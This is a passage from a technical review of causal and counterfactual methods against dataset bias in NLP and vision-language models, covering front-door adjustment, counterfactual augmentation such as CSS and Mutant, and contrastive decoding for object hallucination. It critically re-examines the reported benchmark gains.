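BAI has the highest score on all three challenge sets. On fact verification it also gains 4.5 points on ordinary data, which we would not expect from a method that merely avoids the usual answer. The PAWS result is much weaker evidence than the score suggests, because only about 28% of the 677 pairs are paraphrases. A system that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 72%, more than any method in the table. BAI also loses almost 7 points on QQP. Yu and colleagues selected training checkpoints on the challenge sets, so all the gains are somewhat optimistic.

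In their ablations, accuracy on HANS depended on the choice of environments. Random environments left it at 62.4%, and extra classifiers without environments reached only 62.6%. With a single round of training and five environments, grouping by genre gave 63.2%, by word overlap 65.6%, by the reference model's confidence 67.7%, and by the learned division 69.9%. Two learned environments gave 72.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data to 79.7%, compared with 82.3% for the full method, which starts with five environments, and 83.9% for a single round with five.

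The learned environments are probably not confounders. A confounder causes both the text and the label, but step 2 assigns environments using the reference model's loss, which depends on the text and label, so an environment is a consequence of them. Yu and colleagues describe their two coarse environments as easy and hard examples, and attribute the difference to the preferences of crowd workers. But a bias-only model would also separate easy examples from hard ones, so BAI may work for much the same reason as training against such a model. BAI's test-time average also weights the classifiers equally, whereas the backdoor formula would weight each one by the size of its environment.

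### Adjusting through a mediator

When the confounder cannot be observed, front-door adjustment offers another route. It needs a mediator m that carries the whole effect of x on y and that the confounder does not affect directly:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The first factor is the probability that the input leads to each value of the mediator, which can be estimated from observational data because x and m have no common cause. The inner sum is the effect of the mediator on the label, computed by a backdoor adjustment with x′ in place of the confounder. The confounder can distort this relation only through x, so averaging over all inputs x′ removes the distortion.

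*Causal Walk* applies the formula to claims that need several pieces of evidence. In the training set of PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims, one sentence saying that a post was flagged occurs 85 times, mostly with the label "refutes". The mediator is a reasoning path, a sequence of sentences that starts at the claim and moves through the evidence. A small network gives each step a probability, and the probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. The method keeps the three most probable paths. For the inner sum, it uses a dictionary of training examples, five vectors per label, with attention and the softmax approximation.

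The table gives accuracy in percent. The hard version of PolitiHop replaces the irrelevant sentences with misleading ones written by GPT-4. CLEVER subtracts the output of a claim-only model, and here it uses a graph network as its encoder.

| Model | PolitiHop | Hard PolitiHop | FEVER | FEVER-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the joined text | 76.0 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 59.1 |
| CLEVER with graph encoder | 78.0 | 75.5 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
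| Causal Walk, no adjustment | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.9 | 60.9 |
| Causal Walk | 80.0 | 79.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

The adjustment adds 1 to 3 points. PolitiHop has about 200 test claims, so a 3-point difference is about six claims. On a symmetric version of PolitiHop, where guessing would give 50%, Causal Walk scored 57.0% and the other models about 52%.

The network in *Causal Walk* does not satisfy the front-door condition, which requires the whole effect of the claim and evidence on the label to pass through the path. The path encoder starts from a summary of the entire graph, so information from sentences outside the path can reach the label. Training the path on annotations of the relevant evidence lowered accuracy on PolitiHop from 80.0% to 78.0%. *Causal Walk* attributes this to the small number of relevant sentences, which makes the walk too narrow and lets errors build up on unfamiliar data.

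*Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) uses the same formula for video, with the features the network attends to as the mediator.

### Chains of thought as the mediator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, use front-door adjustment with large language models, without access to their logits. The mediator is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

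1. Sample 40 chains for a question, embed them with a fine-tuned BERT, and group them into eight clusters.
2. Keep the chain closest to the centre of each cluster. Its probability P(r | do(x)) is the cluster's share of the 40 chains.
3. For each of the eight chains, retrieve training examples with similar faulty reasoning. Show the model these examples with wrong and corrected chains, and ask it ten times to improve its own chain.
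4. Weight each answer's share of the ten responses by the cluster's probability, and add up the results.

In one example, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000 that will gain 2.5%, or electronics for $8,000 that will gain 1.2%. The better profit is $125, but many chains choose the electronics because the electronics have the higher final value, and answer $96. In a plain vote over 40 chains, $96 wins 19 to 18. After the procedure, $125 has a weight of 0.755 and $96 has 0.1725.

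Much of that change seems to come before step 3. The chains kept for six of the eight clusters already reach $125, and those clusters hold 82.5% of the weight, although only 45% of the chains in the plain vote reached that answer. The clusters therefore probably mix right and wrong chains, and the central chain happened to be right in the larger ones.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The altered language inference data contain automatic edits such as added sentences and swapped antonyms.

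| Test | Plain vote over 40 chains | Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| MATH (algebra) | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| Language inference, original | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Language inference, altered | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| FEVER | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 79.1 | 82.3 |

The gains are slightly larger on the altered and symmetric data than on the original data, as expected if the method reduces bias. But the largest gains in the table are in mathematics, where the test data do not target any known shortcut. Showing the model how similar mistakes were corrected would help there whether or not a confounder exists. The weights matter, since a simple majority vote over the 80 final answers scored 45.1% on MATH, below plain voting. Extra computation does not fully explain the gains, because Causal Prompting also did better than plain voting when both used the same amount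 of computation.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden confounder may also affect the chain of thought, which would violate the front-door condition. They omit this effect to keep the graph simple, arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. They also run the procedure only on questions where the 40 chains disagree enough, and report results for the best threshold on each dataset. On classification tasks, accuracy fell sharply when they applied it to every question, because examples that pair a wrong chain with a corrected one tend to make the model change right answers too. An adjustment for a confounder should apply to every question, so this behaviour fits better with a procedure for rechecking doubtful answers.

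## Training on counterfactual examples

Researchers can break a correlation by changing the training data instead of adjusting for a confounder. A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with a small edit that, for a known reason, changes or preserves the correct answer. If the training data contain a photograph of yellow bananas and a copy in which the bananas are green, a model cannot fit both by answering "yellow" from the question alone.

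### Masking the object that a question is about

Chen, Yan and colleagues make such copies automatically in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020). Their method, CSS, edits either the image or the question of each training example, with equal probability. For the question "What color is the kite?" and the answer "green", an image edit works as follows:

1. Find candidate objects. A detector has already divided the image into labelled boxes. CSS compares the labels with the nouns in the question and answer, using word vectors, and keeps the closest matches.
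2. Score each candidate by its influence on the right answer. The score is the gradient of the model's probability for "green" with respect to the object's features, summed over the features.
3. Choose the critical objects. A softmax turns the scores into shares, and CSS takes the highest-scoring objects until their shares add up to more than 0.65.
4. Remove the critical objects and keep the rest of the image.
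5. Assign a new answer. CSS shows the model only the critical objects. If "green" is among its top answers, CSS assumes that these objects held the evidence and stops counting "green" as correct for the edited image. Otherwise "green" stays.

An edited example often has no correct answer, so every candidate answer has a target of zero. Question edits follow the same steps, except that CSS masks the most influential word outside the question type, which here would leave "What color is the ...?"

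The last step relies on the model that CSS is supposed to correct. Suppose the model treats the tablecloth as the critical object for a question about the color of yellow bananas. The bananas remain in the edited image, so "yellow" is still right. But if the model answers from its prior, it predicts "yellow" even when given only the tablecloth, and CSS then removes the correct label.

The table gives percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2 for four ways of training the UpDn attention model.

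| Training method | Without CSS | With CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.68 | 41.16 |
| Product of experts | 39.86 | 48.32 |
| RUBi | 45.23 | 46.67 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.45 | 58.95 |

The 58.95% that later papers quote for CSS is therefore the result of combining it with learned-mixin. CSS adds only 1.5 points to ordinary training, perhaps because the examples with edited images lack answers. A model that ignores the image is trained on the same question once with its answer and once with none, which halves the score it learns for every answer and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

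With learned-mixin, the bias-only model still gives the usual answer a high score when the object is missing, so the main model has to lower its score for that answer further. Some of the 6.5-point gain probably comes from this stronger correction of the prior. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 69.81% to 84.37% on VQA-CP v2 but fell from 77.85% to 73.25% on VQA v2. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by 2.7 points on VQA-CP v2.

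Chen and colleagues also report that CSS makes models rely on objects that are more relevant. They measure relevance by the similarity between an object's label and the nouns in the question and answer. For the most influential object, this similarity rose from 29.67 to 33.43. But CSS uses the same similarity to choose its candidate objects, so the measure partly tests whether the model learned the selection rule used in training.

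The extended version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, replaces the yes-or-no decision in step 5 with a soft one. If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.7 from the critical objects alone, the edited image gets a target of 0.3 for "green". The method also removes any box that overlaps a critical object by at least 60%, because the box may still show the kite. A contrastive loss pushes the model's output for an example towards its output for another example with the same question type and answer, and away from its output for edited or mismatched examples.

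This version, built on learned-mixin, reached 61.66% on VQA-CP v2. It reached 61.13% when only masked examples served as contrasts and 60.74% when only mismatched ones did, so the careful choice of what to mask contributed little to the contrastive step. On GQA-OOD, the same model scored 42.90% on rare answers, the same as plain UpDn, and 46.97% on common ones, 2.5 points below UpDn. A different contrastive loss scored higher on GQA-OOD, with 44.31% on rare answers and 50.14% on common ones, but lower on VQA-CP v2, with 55.38%.

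### Edited and mismatched images

Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues make larger edits in *MUTANT* (2020) and give most of them a definite answer. They remove objects that the question mentions and fill the gap with an image-generating network. Removing one of three people changes the answer to "How many people are there?" from "three" to "two", and removing every instance of an object changes the answer to whether it is present from "yes" to "no". For colour questions, they invert the object's colours and use the name of the colour closest to the result as the answer. This can produce blue bananas, but they avoid choosing plausible colours because doing so could leak answers from the test set.

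The question edits add a negation, replace an object's name with the name of something not in the picture, or mask a word. The answer to a masked question is either a broad category, such as "color", or "can't say". Some labels are arbitrary. For example, if a man's shirt is blue, "What is not the color of the man's shirt?" has many correct answers, but the only label is "magenta".

The procedure yields about 680,000 edited examples, 1.5 for each original. Adding them to UpDn's training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.74% to 50.16%. Changes to the model and its loss raised it further, to 61.72%. One change makes the model predict the type of question and rule out answers that do not suit it, regardless of how common the remaining answers are. This preserves the useful part of the language prior, which CF-VQA also tries to do. Another change penalises the model if its answers to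 an original and its edited copy differ by more or less than the correct answers do.

SSL, the method of Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, does not edit anything. It pairs each question with a random image from the same training batch and penalises the model for still giving the original answer:

L = L_VQA + α · average of P(a | q, random image)

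Here a is the original answer, and α was 3 in the best version. The method needs no new labels and resembles the random-image baseline that Teney and colleagues used to criticise VQA-CP. It assumes that a random image does not support the original answer, which is doubtful for yes/no questions. For example, if the answer to "Are there any people?" is "yes" for the original image, it will also be "yes" for many random photographs.

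The table gives percent accuracy. CSS is the original version with learned-mixin, and all methods use UpDn.

| Method | VQA-CP v2: all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 |
| Mutant | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 | 62.56 |
| SSL | 57.59 | 86.53 | 29.87 | 50.03 | 63.73 |

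All three methods raise accuracy on "other" questions by 2 to 5 points, whereas CF-VQA with UpDn does not. SSL does not lose accuracy on VQA v2, but its gain did not carry over to VQA-VS.

### The objection that new examples change the prior

Niu and colleagues leave these methods out of their direct comparison with CF-VQA. VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model trained on skewed answers memorises the skew, and they object that generated examples change the training prior. This objection affects how to interpret VQA-CP scores, but it is no reason to avoid generated examples when a system's builders can edit the training set.

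Gokhale and colleagues come closest to a reply, saying that their edits use no knowledge of the test answers. They compared answer frequencies for "how many", "what sport" and "what color" questions and found that the frequencies in the edited data stay close to those in the training data, except for the new category answers.

That comparison leaves out yes/no questions, where the gain was largest. Negating a question swaps "yes" and "no", so if 90% of the original questions are answered "yes", 90% of the negated copies are answered "no". VQA-CP v2 has about 183,000 yes/no questions in training, and Mutant adds 237,611 negated questions, some of them about colours. The training prior for yes/no questions must therefore have become much flatter, so the objection holds for these questions.

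There is better evidence that Mutant does not over-correct. Gokhale and colleagues trained an LXMERT-based version on VQA-CP v2 with the edited data, and it scored 69.52% on the VQA-CP v2 test set. Without retraining, it scored 67.63% on VQA v2's standard test set. The same model therefore did well under both sets of answer frequencies, which the usual practice of retraining on VQA v2 cannot show. Adding learned-mixin to Mutant with UpDn lowered accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 61.72% to 55.38%, with a drop of almost 10 points on "other" questions, so a further correction for the prior did harm once the data were more balanced.

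### Real questions with new images

Edited images and sentences can look unnatural. Kil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering the Unknown Knowns*, avoid this by moving existing questions to other training images and deriving the answers by rule. If an object detector finds every noun in a yes/no question, the answer is "yes", and if it finds only some of them, the answer is "no". For "how many" questions, they count the annotated objects. They discard a question when the rules give the wrong answer for its original image. They report gains on VQA v2 as well as VQA-CP.

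The rules ignore relations between objects. For a picture of a cat beside a pillow, they would assign the answer "yes" to "Is there a cat on the pillow?" *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and Xiao, 2022) reports that human checkers found only 52.2% of the yes/no answers correct, hardly better than chance.

They instead take the answers from two trained models, one that does well on ordinary data and one that does well on shifted data. For each new pair of question and image, they average the two predictions, giving less weight to the one closer to the answer frequencies in the training data for that question type. The new labels thus depend on the same question types that define the VQA-CP split.

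### Sentences edited by people and by models

The best-known edited texts come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2019). Crowd workers rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and rewrote premises or hypotheses from SNLI to fit each of the two other labels. *PairCFR* (2024), which adds a contrastive loss to training on such pairs, reports that the dataset has 2,440 reviews with one edited version each and 2,266 sentence pairs with four edited versions each.

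The table gives percent accuracy for language inference models trained on different mixtures of this data.

| Training data | Ordinary test pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 ordinary pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary and edited pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
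| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

When both training sets contain 8,300 pairs, training on the mixture that includes edits gives scores 20 points higher on edited premises and 3.5 points higher on edited hypotheses than ordinary training, but 4.3 points lower on ordinary pairs. The edits also weaken the hypothesis-only prior, since a network given only the hypotheses scored 69% on SNLI after ordinary training and 44% after training on the mixture. However, the same kind of worker made the training and test edits, so the gains may partly come from learning how these workers edit.

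Editing texts by hand is slow and expensive, so Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, generate counterfactuals automatically. They use statistical matching, which compares texts that are similar apart from the word in question, to find words that probably cause the label. They then replace those words with antonyms and reverse the label. Ordinary classifiers lost 10% to 37% of their accuracy on human-edited texts, and the generated data are meant to reduce that loss.

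*DISCO* (2022) uses GPT-3, a large language model, to rewrite phrases in language inference examples, then filters the results with a second model trained on the task. Adding the filtered data to WANLI, a dataset written jointly by people and GPT-3, raised accuracy on human-edited pairs and on edited SNLI-hard examples by more than 30%. The gain on edited WANLI examples was marginal, probably because the added data differ greatly from WANLI.

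### When edits create a new shortcut

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained models on the human-edited SNLI data and tested them on other language inference datasets and on challenge examples. These models generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust on the challenge examples. Matching the amount of data matters because any extra examples may help.

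Joshi and He explain such results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) by the narrow range of edits. The mechanism is easy to see with two cues that both legitimately point to the label, each agreeing with it in 90% of the original examples. Suppose the editor always reverses the first cue along with the label and leaves the second alone:

| | Originals | Edited copies | Together |
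|---|---|---|---|
| First cue agrees with the label | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second cue agrees with the label | 90% | 10% | 50% |

In the combined data, the second cue does not predict the label, so a model learns to ignore it. The model then has to guess on test data that contain only the second cue. Editing removes the influence of spurious features in the same way, by breaking the link between the label and whatever the editor left unchanged. The data do not show whether the unchanged feature was spurious or informative.

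Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. If workers usually turn an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", the edited data link "not" to contradiction even more closely than SNLI does. Joshi and He found both effects in crowdsourced data. There was already a sign of the first effect in the results of Kaushik and colleagues, where training on 3,300 edited premises gave 50.1% accuracy on edited hypotheses, compared with 59.5% from half as many ordinary pairs.

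More edits of the same kind may not help. *CREST* (2023) describes a method that automatically finds and rewrites the decisive words of a film review. Adding edits equal to 4% of the training set improved accuracy on every out-of-distribution dataset, by more than human edits did. With edits equal to 85% of the set, accuracy on those datasets began to fall, although it rose again when every review had an edited copy. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) address the narrowness of such edits by letting a language model rewrite more of each review. This improved sentiment classification in-domain and out-of-distribution, and in some settings did better than human edits.

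### What the editor has to know

Editing assumes that the editor knows which features determine the label and changes all of them and nothing else. CSS identifies these features from gradients and matching nouns, and Mutant from the objects a question names. For the film reviews, human readers identify them.

*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) also relies on human input, masking the image regions that human attention maps mark as important. Niu and colleagues list its accuracy as 62.4% on held-out VQA-CP v2 training questions and 46.8% on the test set. Its test gain over UpDn is much smaller than CSS's, but it loses little accuracy where the training prior still holds.

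It is harder to check whether an edit worked as intended when the images are generated. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) provides automatically generated pairs of images and captions that differ in a small detail. Adding 20,892 of them to the training data improved image-caption matching, even on ordinary MS-COCO test data. Keeping only the examples that human annotators had labelled correctly gave similar results, so faulty examples did little harm. However, part of the benefit may come from more varied data.

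*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), the follow-up to the film review study, tested people's judgement of which words matter by adding increasing amounts of noise to the words they had marked as the reason for a review's label. When noise fully replaced the marked words, the accuracy of a support vector machine, a simple classifier, fell from 79.9% to 75.9% on Yelp reviews and from 73.2% to 70.3% on Amazon reviews. But BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 76.2% to 79.3%.

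Although BERT can learn to predict the label from the rest of the text, the marked words may still be causes of the label, since reviewers tend to state their verdict more than once. But if an editor changes only those words, other evidence of the original verdict remains under the opposite label, and the model learns to disregard that evidence.

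## The same subtraction in large vision-language models

Most users of large vision-language models cannot afford to retrain them, so they have little use for counterfactual training examples. Test-time subtraction needs no training, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to these models under the name contrastive decoding.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

CF-VQA scores a fixed list of 3,000 answers once per question, whereas a large vision-language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. At every step, the language model gives each token in its vocabulary a logit. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to probabilities computed from the logits.

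Much of the prior comes from the language model, which has learned from large amounts of text that bananas are usually yellow. A common result is object hallucination, in which the model describes things that are not in the picture. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) studied five early models and analysed the invented objects for four of them. Roughly half of those objects were among the ten most common in MS-COCO, an image collection used in much of the models' training data.

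Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice at every step, once with the real image v and once with a noisy copy v′. The score of a token y is

score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | v, x) − α · logit(y | v′, x)

where x is the question plus the words written so far, and α sets the strength of the contrast. Leng and colleagues use α = 1. One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana. The table works through one step of the answer with invented logits.

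| Next word | Logit, real image | Logit, noisy image | Score | Probability, real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 55% |
| black | 2.8 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 45% |
| Tuesday | −2.0 | −10.0 | 6.0 | 0.4% |

The subtraction moves "black" ahead of "yellow" because the noise reduces support for "black" far more. But it ranks "Tuesday" first, only because that absurd word is even less likely with the noisy image than with the real one. A plausibility cut-off prevents this by discarding every token whose probability with the real image is below β times that of the most likely token. With the usual β = 0.1, the threshold here is 5.5%, so "Tuesday" drops out and "black" gets a probability of 83%.

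The formula corrects less strongly than CF-VQA's. Suppose the noisy image left the model with exactly its prior. CF-VQA divides the model's probability by the prior, which leaves only the evidence term p(e | y, b) from Bayes' rule. With α = 1, contrastive decoding instead computes

p(y | e, b)² / p(y | b) ∝ p(e | y, b)² · p(y | b)

so it counts the evidence twice and still keeps the prior. If the prior for "yes" is 0.8 and the model's probability is 0.7, dividing by the prior gives 0.37, while contrastive decoding gives 0.58 and still answers "yes". However large α is, the ranking never goes beyond dividing by the prior once. This guarantee depends on the noisy image producing the prior.

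### What a model makes of noise

In CF-VQA, a constant replaces the missing image and represents random guessing, while a separate question branch supplies the prior. A large vision-language model has no such branch, so Leng and colleagues add noise to the image and assume that the model then falls back on what its training data made likely. They show that, for an image of a black banana, the model's probability for "black" falls as noise increases, and it favours "yellow" and "green". The model also hallucinates more of the objects common in MS-COCO.

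The assumption is less plausible for a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?" A picture of noise shows no chair, so "no" is a reasonable answer whatever the language prior. Subtracting the noisy run then lowers the score of "no" and raises that of "yes", whether or not the real picture contains a chair.

### Gains on POPE

POPE, the standard test of object hallucination, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Li and colleagues took 500 images from MS-COCO and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image ("adversarial"). Three of the five models they tested answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, so their accuracy was only between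 50% and 54%.

Li and colleagues also built such questions for images from two other datasets. Leng and colleagues tested three models on 27,000 questions from all three sources. Contrastive decoding raised the models' accuracy by up to 5.8 points. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MS-COCO images, without and with the subtraction. Precision is the percentage of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the percentage of questions about present objects that the model answers with "yes".

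| Absent objects | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 → 87.7 | 92.1 → 91.4 | 72.8 → 83.3 |
| Popular | 81.9 → 85.4 | 88.9 → 86.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 → 80.9 | 83.1 → 79.5 | 72.8 → 83.3 |

For LLaVA-1.5, recall rises by more than 10 points and precision falls in every row, so the model gained by answering "yes" more often. A method that removed hallucinations should raise precision. Precision did rise for InstructBLIP, another of the three models, from 81.7% to 88.6% on random objects, with almost no change in recall.

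The supplement contains two more reasons for doubt. The baseline samples its answers, an odd choice for yes/no questions. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1% on random objects without the subtraction and 88.5% with it, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 4.4 under sampling. On MME, a broader benchmark of perception and reasoning, the cut-off (β) also mattered more than the contrast (α). Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the perception score from 1,341 to 1,474, while scores for α between 0.25 and 1 differed by less than 30 points.

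### The re-analysis by Yin and colleagues

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination and trace its gains on POPE to two causes:

- The subtraction pushes answers towards "yes". This helps on POPE because half of the correct answers are "yes" and most models they tested say it less often than that.
- The plausibility cut-off makes sampling behave like greedy decoding, which is more accurate.

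They studied visual contrastive decoding and two related methods that build the second run differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that the model attends to least.

The test for the shift towards "yes" used greedy decoding for every method, so that the cut-off could not raise scores by making sampling greedier. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters answered "yes" to 39.2% of the questions about random objects in MS-COCO images, and to 28.2% when given only the noisy image. The noise made the model say "no" more often, so subtracting the noisy run raised the share of "yes" to 46.4%, close to the correct 50%. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. The subtraction raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from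 80.9% to 78.0%.

They then built two controls that favour "yes" without a second run. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives the same model's accuracy on MS-COCO images and, in brackets, its share of "yes" answers, both in percent.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
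|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 (39.2) | 85.8 (40.4) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 (46.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 85.1 (45.1) | 82.3 (47.9) |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6 (40.2) | 86.2 (41.6) | 83.7 (44.0) |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 (44.2) | 87.3 (46.5) | 83.6 (50.1) |

Answering "yes" in close cases scores higher than both contrastive methods in all three columns, although it gives the model no new information about the image. Inverted guessing scored well on VQA-CP, which exposed a similar weakness in that benchmark.

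Yin and colleagues illustrate the cut-off with a question about a cell phone that is not in the image. LLaVA-1.5 assigns 8.8% to "yes" and 91.2% to "no", so sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 9.1%, which removes "yes" and makes the model always answer correctly. On GQA images, where the model's answers were already fairly balanced, the cut-off without any subtraction raised accuracy by 1.6 points on random objects, 1.3 on popular ones and 1.2 on adversarial ones. Full visual contrastive decoding raised it by 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points.

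Yin and colleagues' claim that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gain is too strong in general. On random objects in MS-COCO images, where LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too rarely, the cut-off contributed 1.8 of the 4.2 points that the full method gained over sampling. The shift towards "yes" can explain the rest. That shift cannot explain the gain for InstructBLIP, which they did not test, because its precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" less often after the subtraction. The cut-off could still explain that gain.

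Results on benchmarks without a suitable imbalance are further evidence against the method. With greedy decoding, the subtraction lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390. It also raised the share of captions that mention an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Does the subtraction single out hallucinations?

A control can match a method's score without proving that the method works in the same way, so Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how the subtraction affects individual answers. For the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered with "yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly, they recorded how far each method moved the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no". A useful correction would lower "yes" relative to "no" for the wrong answers and leave the correct ones alone.

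| Method | Average shift, wrong "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Chance of ranking a wrong "yes" as more suspect than a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | +3.32 | +3.60 | 52% |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 64% |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 69% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Visual contrastive decoding increased the model's confidence in 96.5% of the hallucinated answers. One reason is that the second run, on the noisy image, still contains information about the object. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal state in that run whether the object was present, so part of this signal cancels in the subtraction.

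Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with one constant added to the "yes" logit for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for visual contrastive decoding. They chose that constant on the test questions, which gives it an advantage. But applying the average shift from visual contrastive decoding equally to every question also reached 86.5%. The variation in the shift from one image to another, which is supposed to provide the correction, therefore made the results worse.

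With greedy decoding, 50.0% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned absent objects, compared with 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and 29.4% for InternVL3 (8 billion), both newer models. With visual contrastive decoding, the rates were higher, at 57.2% for LLaVA-1.5, 28.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 33.5% for InternVL3. Replacing the contrastive term with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4% on LLaVA-1.5.

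Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, reach a more favourable conclusion about some of the methods. They agree that the cut-off and the preference for "yes" distort the usual scores, so they designed a test without either. They paired each of 2,000 MS-COCO images with five object names. In the main version, only one of the five objects is in the image, and some of the absent ones are typical of the scene. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and its last column gives the percentage of questions on which the subtraction favours the object that is present. AvisC, like SID, uses attention to select the parts of the image for its second run.

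| Method | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 | Favours the present object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 71.1 | 71.1 | – |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 69.2 | 63.3 | 41.6 |
| ICD | 77.5 | 83.2 | 93.6 |
| SID | 81.5 | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| AvisC | 83.1 | 87.2 | 98.3 |

Visual contrastive decoding does harm here too, and a stronger contrast makes it worse. The results for SID are compatible with those of Bendre and colleagues. SID raises the score of "yes" for absent objects, which is a fault when the question is whether a chair is present. But it raises that score by 1.5 more for present objects, which helps when the model has to choose between a chair and a table. For visual contrastive decoding, the difference is only 0.3.

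Some of the gains may come simply from sharpening the answer distribution, because Chen and colleagues score sampled answers. If the second run gave all five options the same logit, the subtraction at α = 1 would double the gaps between their logits. The top option would not change, but sampling would pick it more often. Sharpening cannot explain why SID gets worse at α = 3. The benefit also depends on the model. On InstructBLIP with 7 billion parameters, ICD lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%, while AvisC raised it to 71.3%.

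### Interventions on attention

*Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents CausalMM, which derives a similar subtraction from a causal graph. In the graph, the priors of the image encoder and of the language model are confounders that affect both attention (how the model weights the parts of its input) and output. CausalMM leaves the image unchanged and replaces the attention weights with random, uniform or reversed ones. In the image encoder only, it can also use shuffled weights. Unlike Causal Prompting, it needs access to the model's internals.

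With ℓ for the ordinary logit, ℓ_v for the logit after altering the image encoder's attention, and ℓ_t for the logit after altering the language model's attention, the score is

ℓ + γ · [(ℓ − ℓ_v) + (ℓ − ℓ_t)]

This is Leng and colleagues' formula with two additional runs instead of one, and γ in place of α. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 5.37% on POPE and gains of up to 164 points on MME. They also report large improvements on VLind-Bench, which tries to separate reliance on the language prior from failures of perception and gaps in common knowledge.

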